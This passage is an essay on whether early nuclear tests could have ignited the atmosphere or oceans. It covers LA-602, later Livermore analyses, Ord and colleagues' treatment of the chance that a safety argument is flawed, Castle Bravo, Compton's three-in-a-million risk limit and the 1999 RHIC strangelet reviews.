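Heating a speck of air to 10 MeV would not ignite the atmosphere, because most of the reaction's energy would escape the speck. When two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and helium, the helium nucleus, being lighter, carries off about 15 of the 17.7 MeV released. If it leaves the hot region before colliding with enough other particles, that energy no longer helps sustain the reaction. In ordinary air it would stop within about 20 centimetres, mostly by giving energy to electrons. In extremely hot air, the electrons already move so fast that they slow it much less, and LA-602 puts the distance at about 57 metres. A bomb would therefore have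 to heat a sphere of roughly that radius.

LA-602 also considers the reaction that makes oxygen and carbon. These fragments have much larger charges than helium, so they interact more strongly with the particles around them and stop sooner, and a sphere only 7 metres in radius would be large enough. But this reaction releases only about 10.5 MeV, so if it were the only one taking place, a safety factor of 1.6 would rise to about 2.7.

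The energy needed is easy to estimate for both spheres. Air at sea level has about 5 × 10²⁵ nuclei per cubic metre. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each has an average kinetic energy of 15 MeV, one and a half times the temperature. The latest estimate of the Trinity bomb's yield is about 25,000 tons of TNT, or 6.5 × 10²⁶ MeV.

| | Magnesium and helium | Oxygen and carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the sphere | 57 metres | 7 metres |
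| Volume | 776,000 cubic metres | 1,400 cubic metres |
| Nuclei in the sphere | 3.9 × 10³¹ | 7.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Energy to bring the nuclei to 10 MeV | 5.8 × 10³² MeV | 1.1 × 10³⁰ MeV |
| Energy needed, divided by Trinity's yield | about 900,000 | about 1,700 |
| The same, if only 1% of the yield heats the air | about 90 million | about 170,000 |

For the larger sphere, the Trinity bomb fell short by a factor of roughly a million. The electrons would need heating as well, which might raise the energy required by half, but this barely changes the shortfall. The last row is included because LA-602 estimates that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air in this way, with the rest escaping as radiation.

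LA-602 expresses the shortfall as an amount of bomb material. A kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if every nucleus splits. To heat the larger sphere, a bomb would have to use up well over a thousand tonnes of either metal if all the energy went into the air, and more than a hundred thousand tonnes if only 1% did. The core of the Trinity bomb weighed about six kilograms. The part of the abstract quoted in Discover Magazine's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives the necessary size as more than 1,000 cubic metres. That much uranium would weigh about 19,000 tonnes, so if anything LA-602 overstated what a bomb could do.

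The energy would also have to arrive very quickly. With a safety factor of 1.6, each nucleus in air at 10 MeV would lose about 2 million MeV per second to radiation, so the air would start to cool noticeably within a few microseconds.

For Trinity, this argument is very strong because errors in the details hardly matter. If the dangerous temperature were actually 1 MeV, heating the larger sphere would take a tenth of the energy, and the bomb would still have been about 90,000 times too weak. If helium nuclei traveled half as far as LA-602 estimates, the sphere would have an eighth of the volume, and the bomb would still have been more than 100,000 times too weak before accounting for the 1% limit.

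The argument is weaker for hydrogen bombs. Deuterium nuclei have only one unit of charge, so electrons passing them produce little bremsstrahlung, and less of the bomb's energy turns into radiation while the fuel burns. LA-602 suggests that this might make a hydrogen bomb more dangerous than a fission bomb. The 1% limit does not apply to hydrogen bombs, which can also be far bigger. The Soviet Union's 1961 test, at about 50 million tons of TNT, released 2,000 times as much energy as Trinity. That is less than 1/400 of the energy needed for the 57-metre sphere, but on paper it is enough for the 7-metre one.

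A bomb with enough total energy would still not ignite the air, because its energy spreads through all its own material and leaves it far cooler than 10 MeV (116 billion degrees). Hawkins writes that 3 MeV was about 100 times the calculated ignition temperature of deuterium, and even further above the temperature of a fission bomb. Heat does not flow from a cooler body to a hotter one, so a fireball at a few hundred million degrees cannot heat the surrounding air to 116 billion. A few fast particles from the bomb would have enough energy to start reactions, but to ignite the air they would have to heat the whole sphere.

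Denser air would leave the safety factor unchanged but shrink the sphere that a bomb has to heat. Each nucleus would meet more partners and fuse more often, but the electrons would also meet more nuclei and radiate more, so the safety factor would stay the same. The sphere would shrink because particles travel shorter distances in denser air. If the density doubles, the radius halves, the volume falls to an eighth and the energy needed falls to a quarter. When Advanced Science News asked Wiescher whether a powerful enough bomb could ever burn the atmosphere, he answered that the air was too thin. Water is hundreds of times denser than air, so an underwater explosion calls for a separate calculation, although water itself contains no nitrogen.

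### Protons, steam and leftover particles

LA-602 also considers hydrogen, because steam from an explosion over the sea could add a lot of it to the air. The authors found only two reactions between nitrogen and protons, the nuclei of ordinary hydrogen, that released enough energy to be worth considering. They dismissed one because it needs nitrogen-15, which makes up less than 0.4% of natural nitrogen. In the other, a proton joins an ordinary nitrogen nucleus to make oxygen-15. This releases about 7.3 MeV, less than half of what they had assumed for each reaction between two nitrogen nuclei, and most of it leaves as a gamma ray.

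LA-602 estimates the area that a nitrogen nucleus presents to a proton at about 1 barn, half the value it uses for two nitrogen nuclei. It concludes that even if every proton that touched a nitrogen nucleus reacted with it, protons could not add more danger than the nitrogen calculation already included. This argument is less careful than the one for nitrogen, because LA-602 does not calculate gain and loss separately for air full of steam. It argues instead that the exaggerated nitrogen figures leave enough margin to cover that case.

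Bethe wrote that reactions of protons with carbon and nitrogen were thought to be the most important ones in normal stars, and that protons reacted with oxygen about 10,000 times less readily at the same temperature. He reasoned that nuclear reactions must be rarer in the material around an atomic bomb than in stars, because that material is much cooler than the centre of a star. Steam consists of hydrogen and oxygen, so most of the nuclei a proton would meet in a dense cloud of it are of the less reactive kind. Bethe's argument also avoids the details of how electrons lose energy. However, it depends on the temperature staying low, so it would not reassure somebody worried about air at 10 MeV.

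The products of nitrogen fusion might also react again, if fast protons, neutrons and helium nuclei hit fresh nitrogen before they slowed down, and so release more energy. Here, for once, LA-602 could use measurements. Experimenters had fired neutrons and helium nuclei at nitrogen and found that the cross section rose only at certain widely spaced energies, and even there reached only about an eighth of a barn. Protons were expected to behave much as neutrons did. This peak is a sixteenth of the value LA-602 assumes for two nitrogen nuclei, so these later reactions could add little. The measurements did not cover every energy the particles might have had, but they are some of the firmest evidence in LA-602, and they suggest that its general policy did exaggerate the danger.

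### What happens if the hot region grows?

A safety factor of 1.6 would be uncomfortably small if the air had no other way to lose energy. LA-602 identifies another loss, the inverse Compton effect, which grows with the size of the hot region.

Compton had shown in the 1920s that an X-ray can bounce off an electron and lose some of its energy to the electron. If the electron is moving fast enough, the X-ray gains energy instead. Most X-rays escape a small ball of hot air without hitting anything, but in a ball many tens of metres across, many of them hit electrons on the way out and carry off extra energy. This cools the electrons, which then draw more energy from the nuclei.

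LA-602 estimates that this could raise the total loss more than threefold under the most favourable conditions. A threefold increase would lift a safety factor of 1.6 to nearly 5. The estimate is rough, but the direction of the effect is clear. A fire usually keeps its heat better as it grows, but burning air would lose energy faster, at least until it was large enough to trap the radiation. After that, it would cool because space can hold an enormous amount of radiation.

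To estimate how far a reaction could spread before dying out, LA-602 models it moving outwards from the bomb. Once the burning front has travelled some way, the paper treats it as a flat wall of hot gas moving through cold air. Radiation scatters repeatedly on its way out of this wall, gaining energy from the gas as it goes. LA-602 concludes that this extra energy loss would stop the reaction within a distance that is small compared with the depth of the atmosphere. It allows that its numbers may be somewhat wrong, but argues that the front would have to die out eventually.

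LA-602 claims that no bomb could ignite the atmosphere, though for very large bombs the claim depends heavily on this rough estimate. Wiescher and Langanke quote the abstract's statement that no bomb could reach the dangerous temperatures unless it greatly exceeded those "now under consideration", and infer that the danger remained for larger bombs. But in the next sentence, which begins in the passage that Discover Magazine prints, LA-602 considers bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres and says that the inverse Compton effect would make a chain reaction in air impossible even then.

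### What did the authors leave open?

The end of LA-602 is more cautious than the abstract. LA-602 calls a chain reaction impossible on its first page, but concludes on its last that it would be "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spreading is even less likely, while leaving three matters open.

- The reaction might go out and still do terrible damage. If it stopped within a few hundred metres, the authors wrote, the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination of the air might be catastrophic for the whole world. They gave no figures, but the scale is easy to work out. If all the nitrogen within 300 metres of a bomb fused, it would release the energy of about 1.5 million megatons of TNT, or some 60 million Trinity bombs. In practice only part of the nitrogen would react before the air cooled, and no bomb of the time could have started even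 this.
- The air might burn in "some other less simple mode". The authors had shown that a flat, steady front would die out. They had not examined every shape that a burning region could take or every way in which energy could move through it. This gap explains how they could write "impossible" in one place and leave room for doubt in another. The first word applied to the kind of burning they had analysed.
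- The argument was complicated. The authors gave this, along with the lack of experiments, as their reason for wanting further work.

The lack of experiments is easier to deal with than the complexity. An experiment could measure the nitrogen cross section and replace the assumed 2 barns. Without that measurement, choosing a very high value was sensible, and for a bomb as small as Trinity the size argument hardly depended on that choice. But giving every known quantity its most dangerous value does not protect against the errors a complex argument can hide, such as a mistake in the algebra or a process that nobody thought to include.

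The wartime physicists may have missed at least one process, though it was much less dangerous than ignition. Wiescher told Advanced Science News that they overlooked what the bomb's neutrons would do to the air. Neutrons turn some of the nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14, which plants take in and animals eat. Later nuclear tests made so much of it that archaeologists and other scientists now use the excess to date recent remains.

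## Was the answer right, and how sure could anyone have been?

LA-602 ended with a request for further work, and other physicists did much of it over the next three decades. They measured the nitrogen reaction, ran the problem on computers and worked out the conditions under which an ocean or atmosphere could burn. Their results support LA-602's conclusion. It is harder to say how sure anyone could justifiably have been on the morning of the Trinity test, since people can reach a correct answer through an argument they have not checked well enough.

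### Bridgman's objection

Percy Bridgman made roughly this complaint early in 1946, in his letter to Bethe about the coming tests at Bikini. Bridgman, who won a Nobel Prize later that year for his work on high pressures, admitted that he knew little nuclear physics and did not claim to have found a mistake. He objected that even the best human mind "has not imagination enough to envisage what might happen" in such unfamiliar territory. To an outsider, he wrote, the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". He seems to have worried more about his profession than about the sea. He thought that if people later learned that scientists had relied on flimsy evidence, they might turn against science as a whole.

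Bethe's article in the *Bulletin* that March reads like an answer, although he names nobody and many other scientists had also written to him. He began by explaining that most of a bomb's weight is inert material, which has to be heated along with everything else, so the surrounding air or water reaches only about a million degrees. Even at the centre of a star, at 20 million degrees, protons would need several million years to use up the carbon. Bethe estimated that this was at least 10¹⁴ times too slow for an explosion. He thought the most likely reaction at a million degrees was between two protons, which would take billions of years in a star. In water at 20 million degrees, radiation would carry energy away at least 10²⁶ times as fast as any of these reactions could supply it. The sun keeps burning because its radiation takes so long to escape, whereas an underwater fireball is small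 and surrounded by cold water.

Bethe also argued that the physics was more familiar than it looked. The nuclei around a bomb move more slowly than those in ordinary laboratory experiments, he wrote, so the calculation did not require extrapolating to higher energies than physicists had studied, which would have called for caution. Gamow's theory of tunnelling had matched every measurement on light nuclei at low energies. The main danger was an unknown resonance, a particular energy at which two nuclei react unusually easily. Bethe wrote that even the strongest resonance physically possible would fall short of causing a chain reaction by many powers of ten. As a further check, the stars contain the same elements as air and water, and those elements have not burned up. He gave this less weight because astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars also came from theory.

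This account is more confident than the one Teller had given Fermi five months earlier. Bethe seems to have the better case at the temperatures a fission bomb could produce in air. LA-602 also considered air about 100,000 times hotter than that, where physicists had far fewer measurements.

Bethe expected better bombs in the future to be safe too, but he called a detailed study before testing any of them "absolutely essential". He also acknowledged that some scientists might see a remote chance that the theory itself was false, and answered that atomic war was an immeasurably greater danger. He was probably right, but this is a weak answer to Bridgman, because the danger of war was no reason to take an extra risk at Bikini. The navy and army exploded their bomb under water there on 25 July 1946, about three weeks before the date on LA-602.

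### Measuring the nitrogen reaction

Hydrogen bombs made the question more pressing because they could release up to a thousand times as much energy as the Trinity bomb. Wiescher and Langanke write that the fear persisted throughout the American testing programme, and that scientists also considered whether the oxygen nuclei in seawater might fuse. In 1952 the theorist Gregory Breit wrote a report called "Atmospheric Ignition" for a conference at Oak Ridge. At about the same time, experimenters there used their new accelerator to fire nitrogen nuclei at nitrogen. One of them, Alexander Zucker, recalled that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the government wanted the data.

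The Oak Ridge team found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed. Later measurements suggest that the cross section probably never exceeds about 1 barn, compared with the 2 barns used in the report. Halving the cross section halves the energy gain, so LA-602's smallest safety factor would rise from 1.6 to about 3.2. The authors' policy of exaggeration therefore worked as intended for at least the cross section, the quantity they were most unsure of.

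### Dudley's alarm and Livermore's answer

In November 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, published "The Ultimate Catastrophe" in the *Bulletin*, warning that a nuclear explosion might accidentally ignite the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the sea. He cited the odds of three in a million from Pearl Buck's 1959 article. Bethe replied the next year, in a letter that Discover Magazine quotes: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Dudley accepted some of the criticism but suggested other ways a runaway reaction might occur. The *Bulletin*'s editor then closed the correspondence.

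Dudley was wrong about the physics, and some of his ideas, such as energy from the aether, were eccentric. But he also sensibly asked for somebody to repeat the old calculations on a modern computer. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which was then in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to look into it. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, sent back the results within weeks of Dudley's article.

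*LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a simulated 375-megaton bomb, more than seven times as powerful as the largest ever exploded, that released all its energy in a fraction of a microsecond. Batzel's staff gave nitrogen a cross section five times the size of the nuclei. They then held it at 1 barn down to energies so low that, in reality, electrical repulsion would prevent nearly every reaction. The previous section put the break-even point for air at 10 MeV at about 3.2 barns, so these assumptions eliminated LA-602's narrowest margin. The simulated air still cooled at once, and the reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy.

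For the sea, the team assumed a 500-megaton bomb and more than 100 times the real amount of deuterium. After the initial burst, the water added 0.006% to the bomb's energy, equivalent to about 30,000 tons of TNT, or slightly more than the Trinity test. But each reaction requires two deuterium nuclei to collide, so the yield falls with the square of the concentration. Batzel's correction for real seawater reduces the yield by a factor of about 20,000, to the equivalent of a ton or two of TNT. The burning did not spread even in a simulated sea of pure heavy water, in which deuterium replaces all the ordinary hydrogen.

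Batzel also repeated LA-602's argument about trapped radiation, adding that over 99% of the energy would end up as radiation. By then there were also good measurements, which LA-602 had lacked 28 years before they were made. In 1974 experimenters had measured the nitrogen reaction at energies close to the Coulomb barrier, and the cross section fell off below the barrier much as Gamow's theory predicted.

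Livermore had a stake in the answer, since Teller had helped found it and its business was designing hydrogen bombs. But its staff used different methods and much better data than LA-602 did, and by then anyone could compare the two analyses. Batzel's reference list dates the declassification of LA-602 to 2 February 1973, so the 1979 date some historians give is probably a mistake.

### What would it take to burn an ocean?

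Two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Teller's protégé Lowell Wood, published a fuller analysis in *Physical Review A* in 1979. *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* sets out the conditions a planet would have to meet for a nuclear detonation to travel through its air or sea indefinitely.

They considered two kinds of detonation. In one, the hot matter and the radiation passing through it have similar temperatures, as in a fireball that traps its own X-rays. In the other, the matter is much hotter than the radiation, the case that produced LA-602's narrow margin. They also examined chain reactions, in which fast particles from one fusion cause the next before they slow down. The physicist J. R. McNally had proposed such a chain in 1974. Batzel had already answered that the relevant cross sections were more than ten times too small, and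 that other reactions would absorb the particles carrying the chain.

Weaver and Wood concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a detonation under any circumstances. Nitrogen fusion could never supply enough energy to spread. An ocean could detonate only if it contained about twenty times as much deuterium as the real one, or roughly one atom for every 300 of hydrogen instead of one for every 6,000. Even then, setting it off would take about 20 million megatons, which is 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested, but perhaps a sixth of the energy released by the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

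The analysis treats the air or sea as a flat layer, so it does not cover every shape a burning region might take, which was one of the gaps LA-602 left open. A different shape probably would not help the burning spread, because a front that has travelled far from a bomb is nearly flat, and a small, curved one loses energy more easily. Three decades of bomb tests and measurements support the statement that a bomb cannot ignite the atmosphere, and it is about as secure as any in applied physics.

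### The chance that the argument is wrong

The people at Trinity had to decide how far to trust a calculation by a few colleagues. The measurements from the 1950s and 1970s and Livermore's simulations came later.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a simple way to think about this. When experts calculate the chance of a disaster, they really give the chance of a disaster if their argument is sound. But the argument may contain a mistake, so the full chance is

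P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Here X means that the catastrophe happens, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "if", so P(X | A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. If physicists show that ignition is impossible, P(X | A) is zero and the first half of the sum disappears. The second half, the contribution from possible errors in the argument, remains.

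Suppose there is a 1% chance that the calculation has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance that the air ignites if there is one. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in 100,000. Whether the original calculation put the risk at one in a billion or at zero makes almost no difference, because the risk from a possible flaw is so much larger.

| Chance of a flaw in the argument | Chance of disaster if there is a flaw | Resulting risk |
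|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The top row is an example from Ord and colleagues. The middle and bottom rows have the same chance of a flaw, but the risk in the bottom row is a million times smaller, so the risk depends heavily on what would follow from a mistake.

There is some evidence about how often arguments fail. One statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retractions probably understate the problem, since many flawed papers stay in print. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though they know lives depend on it. From this, Ord and colleagues guess that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a slip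 in each simple calculation is not unreasonable. Physicists probably make fewer slips, but a long argument gives them more opportunities.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes mistakes in the calculation from mistakes in the model and in the theory behind it. A spacecraft sent to Mars was lost in 1999 because two teams used different units, which is a mistake of calculation. A model can leave out something that the theory would have covered. The theory can also be incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated in the nineteenth century that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, and checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error, because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity.

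Their main example is a safety argument about particle colliders. In 1999 physicists estimated that a new collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, had a chance below two in a billion per year of creating a form of matter that could consume the Earth. Their argument had about thirty steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. Earlier physicists had used the Earth's survival under natural bombardment by cosmic rays as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had not survived, nobody would have been there to notice. After Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, the estimated risk was even lower.

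The same problem affects the most popular evidence about atmospheric ignition, which is that the world has survived many nuclear tests. Wiescher and Langanke cite the 1961 Soviet test this way. The measured yields are probably better evidence. If air had been close to burning, the larger explosions should have drawn some extra energy from it before the reaction went out.

One objection to the formula is that an unknown flaw might just as easily mean that the risk is lower than the experts think. That is true of a risk of 40%, but an estimate already close to zero can rise much further than it can fall. Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. The physicists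 of 1942 could not say this about the bomb, because one of them had proposed a mechanism.

Other writers have reached similar conclusions from different starting points. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), on how courts should treat such cases, reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a small number is a poor guide to the actual risk, because the chance that somebody has made a mistake must be far larger. In *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, Hatfield (2022) tried two statistical methods that allow for unknown errors in measurements. In three case studies from physics, these methods roughly doubled the central uncertainty but raised the probability of extreme results by many orders of magnitude. He also reports a nuclear power industry estimate of one reactor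 failure per million years of operation, although there have already been accidents in about 15,000 years of total operation.

### Castle Bravo

The best-known mistake by American bomb designers came less than nine years after Trinity. On 1 March 1954, in a test code-named Castle Bravo, they detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. It was the first one the United States had tested that the military could deliver to a target. The bomb's main fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium.

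Lithium has two natural isotopes. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus breaks into helium and tritium, and the tritium then fuses easily with deuterium. The designers at Los Alamos were counting on this reaction and assumed that lithium-7, which makes up more than nine tenths of natural lithium, would contribute nothing. They removed much of it from the fuel. But the very fast neutrons that fusion produces can also break up lithium-7, which makes more tritium and leaves a neutron that can react again. The lithium-7 ended up contributing more energy than the lithium-6.

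The bomb yielded 15 megatons, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The designers had expected 5 megatons according to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, 6 according to a caption in the reissue of Bethe's *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb*, and 4 to 8 according to Ord and colleagues. The yield was therefore about three times the prediction, within a range of roughly two to four. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. No later American test was as powerful. Designers afterwards made lithium-7 the main ingredient of their hydrogen bombs.

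Because of Bravo, Ord is unsure that the wartime physicists successfully managed the risk Teller had raised. He thinks we should require the chance of a major error in such a calculation to be below 1%. Yet Los Alamos made a major error with Bravo in 1954, when its scientists knew much more about fusion and had spent longer on the problem.

Bravo is good evidence that able people, working carefully and with a lot at stake, can leave out an important reaction. It is poor evidence about how often they do so. People remember Bravo because it went wrong, and one famous failure does not give a rate unless we also count the predictions that came out right. A figure of 1% for a serious flaw in the wartime argument still seems reasonable to me—

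and it may have been higher, since so few people had seen the calculation.

### Would a mistake like Bravo's have mattered?

Defenders of the wartime physicists can reply that the margin against ignition was far too large for an error of this size to matter. Even if the physicists had been wrong by a factor of three, heating the 57-metre sphere of air would have taken about 300,000 times the energy of the Trinity bomb. According to Discover Magazine, the energy gained from nitrogen at 11 billion kelvin is about a thousandth of the energy lost. Bethe estimated that the air around a fission bomb is some 10,000 times cooler than that temperature.

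The reply does not work for every part of the argument. A threefold error would have exceeded LA-602's safety factor of 1.6, so anyone who makes this reply has to rely on the bomb's limited energy and temperature.

Physicists in 1945 knew the masses of nitrogen and oxygen nuclei well enough to work out that a neutron chain in air would use up energy at every step. This matters because a critic could also say that the factor of three is beside the point, since Bravo's designers missed a whole reaction and nobody can say in advance how much energy a missing reaction will supply. Lithium-7 surprised the designers because neutrons set off its reaction, and neutrons meet no Coulomb barrier. For air to burn in the same way, neutrons would have to knock more neutrons out of nitrogen or oxygen, as they do from uranium. Removing a neutron takes more than 10 MeV for ordinary nitrogen and more than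 15 MeV for ordinary oxygen.

Scientists who misjudged how hard it is to start fusion have tended to think it easier than it was, as the Berkeley group did early on with deuterium. Hatfield describes the same pattern in attempts to ignite small fuel pellets with lasers. Designers of the National Ignition Facility at Livermore expected to need about 1 megajoule, and at first they failed with 2. Bravo's designers underestimated how much energy their fuel would release once it was burning, which is a different mistake from underestimating how easily fuel ignites.

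So Bravo is evidence mainly about the chance of a flaw, and hardly at all about the chance of disaster if there was one. For Trinity, the chance of disaster given a flaw was probably far below one in a thousand, because the physicists would have had to be wrong about both the repulsion between nuclei and how much air a bomb could heat. If two arguments are independent and each has a 1% chance of a flaw, both fail only once in 10,000 times. These two were not fully independent, since the same few people made both and used the same picture of the bomb. It is also unclear whether the wartime papers included the second argument, although any of the physicists could have done the arithmetic in a few minutes.

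*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, an essay written partly in answer to Ord, praises the physicists for checking at all during a wartime race. Its author thinks Ord puts the original risk too high, but grants that Ord may be right that nobody should bet the fate of the world. The praise seems deserved, but it doesn't show that the physicists checked enough, and Ord's complaint that no outsider reviewed the work is valid even if the risk was tiny.

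Bethe was right that the air could not ignite, but his claim that probabilities had nothing to do with it goes too far. The probability that mattered in 1945 was the chance that he and his colleagues had made a mistake, which was not zero. It was higher in the summer of 1942, when the group had only his first estimate and was badly wrong about deuterium, than after Konopinski had gone over the problem at Los Alamos. By the time of the test, someone who had followed the calculation could reasonably have put the risk far below one in 100,000. Compton had not followed it, so he had much less reason to be confident.

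## How small a risk was small enough?

Compton is also the only person from the wartime project known to have said how large a risk would have made him stop. According to Pearl Buck's article, as quoted by AI Impacts, he said he would not have gone ahead if calculation had shown a chance of more than "approximately three in one million" that the explosion would vaporise the Earth. "Calculation proved the figures slightly less," she wrote, and the project continued. The figure dates from 1959, fourteen years after the test, and survives only in Buck's paraphrase.

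Buck reported both an acceptable-risk limit, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a decision-maker would still go ahead, and a calculated risk just below it. The calculated risk is almost certainly a mistake, but Compton may have believed in the limit, at least by 1959.

### Did Compton mean it?

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) criticises how scientists judge such dangers and finds it hard to understand how any meaningful calculation could have produced the number. But he thinks Compton probably did say it. Compton lived for another three years and, as far as Kent knows, never corrected Buck, although her article portrayed him as gambling with the future of humanity. AI Impacts reaches the same conclusion and adds that Compton was still lecturing in the month before he died.

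Silence is weak evidence, though. The article caused no controversy, so Compton may never have felt any need to reply.

Bethe rejected the figure whenever it came up, but explained it in different ways. In the 1970s, according to Horgan, he said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. When Kent asked him about it in April 2000, through the physicist Kurt Gottfried, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". Both explanations look like guesses because, although Bethe knew the physics, nothing suggests that he knew what Compton and Buck had said to each other.

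Bethe's language also became firmer over the years. Soon after the war, *Time* reported him telling a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely". By 1976 he was calling it "simply impossible", and Horgan quotes him in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* as saying there was "no chance whatever". He may have been more careful with the senators because he was also talking about bombs that nobody had built yet.

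Another reason to doubt Buck's version is that the limit of three in a million seems to conflict with another remark she attributes to Compton, that living under "the slavery of the Nazis" would be preferable to taking a chance on the end of humanity. Taken literally, the remark rules out any chance, so the physicists would have had to prove that ignition was impossible, whereas the limit only required them to show that its probability was low enough. But Compton may have meant any chance worth worrying about.

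It is also odd that the calculation came out just under the limit. The possible answers covered many powers of ten, so a limit chosen beforehand should have been far from the result. Compton may have remembered a single figure that Buck turned into two, or chosen his limit to fit a number he already had in mind. Later writers have garbled the figure further. Horgan, for example, gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

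### Why does LA-602 contain no probability?

LA-602 could not have been the source of Compton's figure. Its safety factor is one rate of energy flow divided by another, and a factor of 1.6 does not correspond to any particular chance of ignition. LA-602 uses a single, exaggerated value for each doubtful quantity, whereas calculating a probability would have required a range of values and some way to judge how likely each was. Kent finds no risk estimate in the report, and no results that could be used to derive one.

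An invented example shows how arbitrary such an estimate would have been. Suppose a physicist in 1945 had guessed that the nitrogen cross section was about 1 barn and assumed that errors in the guess followed a bell curve on a ratio scale, so that the true value was as likely to be double the guess as half of it. Air at 10 MeV could burn only if the true value was above about 3.2 barns.

| Typical error in the guess | Chance that the true value is above 3.2 barns |
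|---|---|
| 20% | about 1 in 11 billion |
| 30% | about 5 in a million |
| 40% | about 3 in 10,000 |

A typical error of 30% gives roughly Compton's number. But nobody had grounds for choosing 30% over 20% or 40%, and that choice changes the answer by a factor of about three million. The answer would also be irrelevant, because no bomb could have made air that hot.

Compton could still have asked his colleagues how confident they were in their argument. If they had put the chance of a serious flaw at 1%, the risk would have met his limit only if the chance of disaster, given such a flaw, was less than about 3 in 10,000. They could have defended that figure for Trinity, but it would have been a judgment about their own reliability, and there is no sign that anyone asked them for one.

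### What do 7,000 expected deaths mean?

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so going ahead at Compton's limit of three in a million meant accepting about 6,900 expected deaths.

The figure of 7,000 deaths is an average. The actual death toll from atmospheric ignition would have been either zero or everyone on Earth. If a million worlds took the same gamble, about three would end and 6.9 billion people would die, an average of 6,900 per world.

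Expected deaths are useful because a tiny probability is easy to dismiss. AI Impacts points out that three in a million is about a person's chance of dying in a single skydiving jump, a risk many people take for fun. At Trinity, igniting the atmosphere would have killed all 2.3 billion people on Earth, almost none of whom knew about the risk.

The sum treats a small chance of losing everyone as equal to 7,000 scattered deaths, from which humanity would recover. It also leaves out other species, human culture and future generations. Kent suggests that people test how much they care about those generations by asking whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die, if the planet stayed habitable. The number of deaths is nearly the same in both cases, so anyone who answers yes must care a great deal about the people who would come later.

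Counting those people makes the expected loss enormous and very uncertain. Kent assumes a population of 10 billion, lives of 100 years and a billion more years on Earth, which gives 10¹⁷ future lives. At Compton's limit, the expected loss would be 300 billion lives. AI Impacts cites an analysis that gives a range of 10¹³ to 10⁵⁴ future people, which puts the expected loss between 30 million and 3 × 10⁴⁸. Even the lowest of these is over 4,000 times the expected loss among people alive in 1945.

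Expected deaths also leave out any lives the project might save. In a war that killed tens of millions, an official could have thought 7,000 expected deaths acceptable if they ended the fighting a week sooner, but would have found 300 billion much harder to justify.

### The collider at Brookhaven

Physicists had to consider such limits again in 1999, when newspapers reported fears about Brookhaven's new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). This time they published their figures and their opinions of those figures. Brookhaven's director appointed a committee, which published *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999). Three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published their own analysis, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999).

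The main worry about smashing gold nuclei together at RHIC was that it might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks in ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would repel other nuclei just as nitrogen nuclei repel each other. A stable, negatively charged one would attract and absorb nuclei, and might keep growing until it had consumed the planet. The committee thought theory alone ruled this out, since several independent arguments would all have to be wrong for it to happen.

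Both groups also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays, which include fast-moving heavy nuclei, have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years. The committee supposed that RHIC was certain to make one dangerous strangelet in ten years and calculated how many the Moon should then have received. Under one set of assumptions, it was about 10,000. Because the Moon still exists, the committee could infer that RHIC's chance of making a dangerous strangelet was below roughly one in 10,000.

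Dar and two colleagues worried that strangelets made on the Moon would be moving too fast to survive, while RHIC might produce slow ones. So they considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any slow strangelets produced there would drift into the gas that forms stars and eventually make some of those stars explode. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. From that rate, they calculated that RHIC had less than two chances in 100 million of destroying the Earth over ten years.

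The table gives the main bounds for a ten-year run. The last column shows each bound multiplied by six billion, roughly the world's population at the time.

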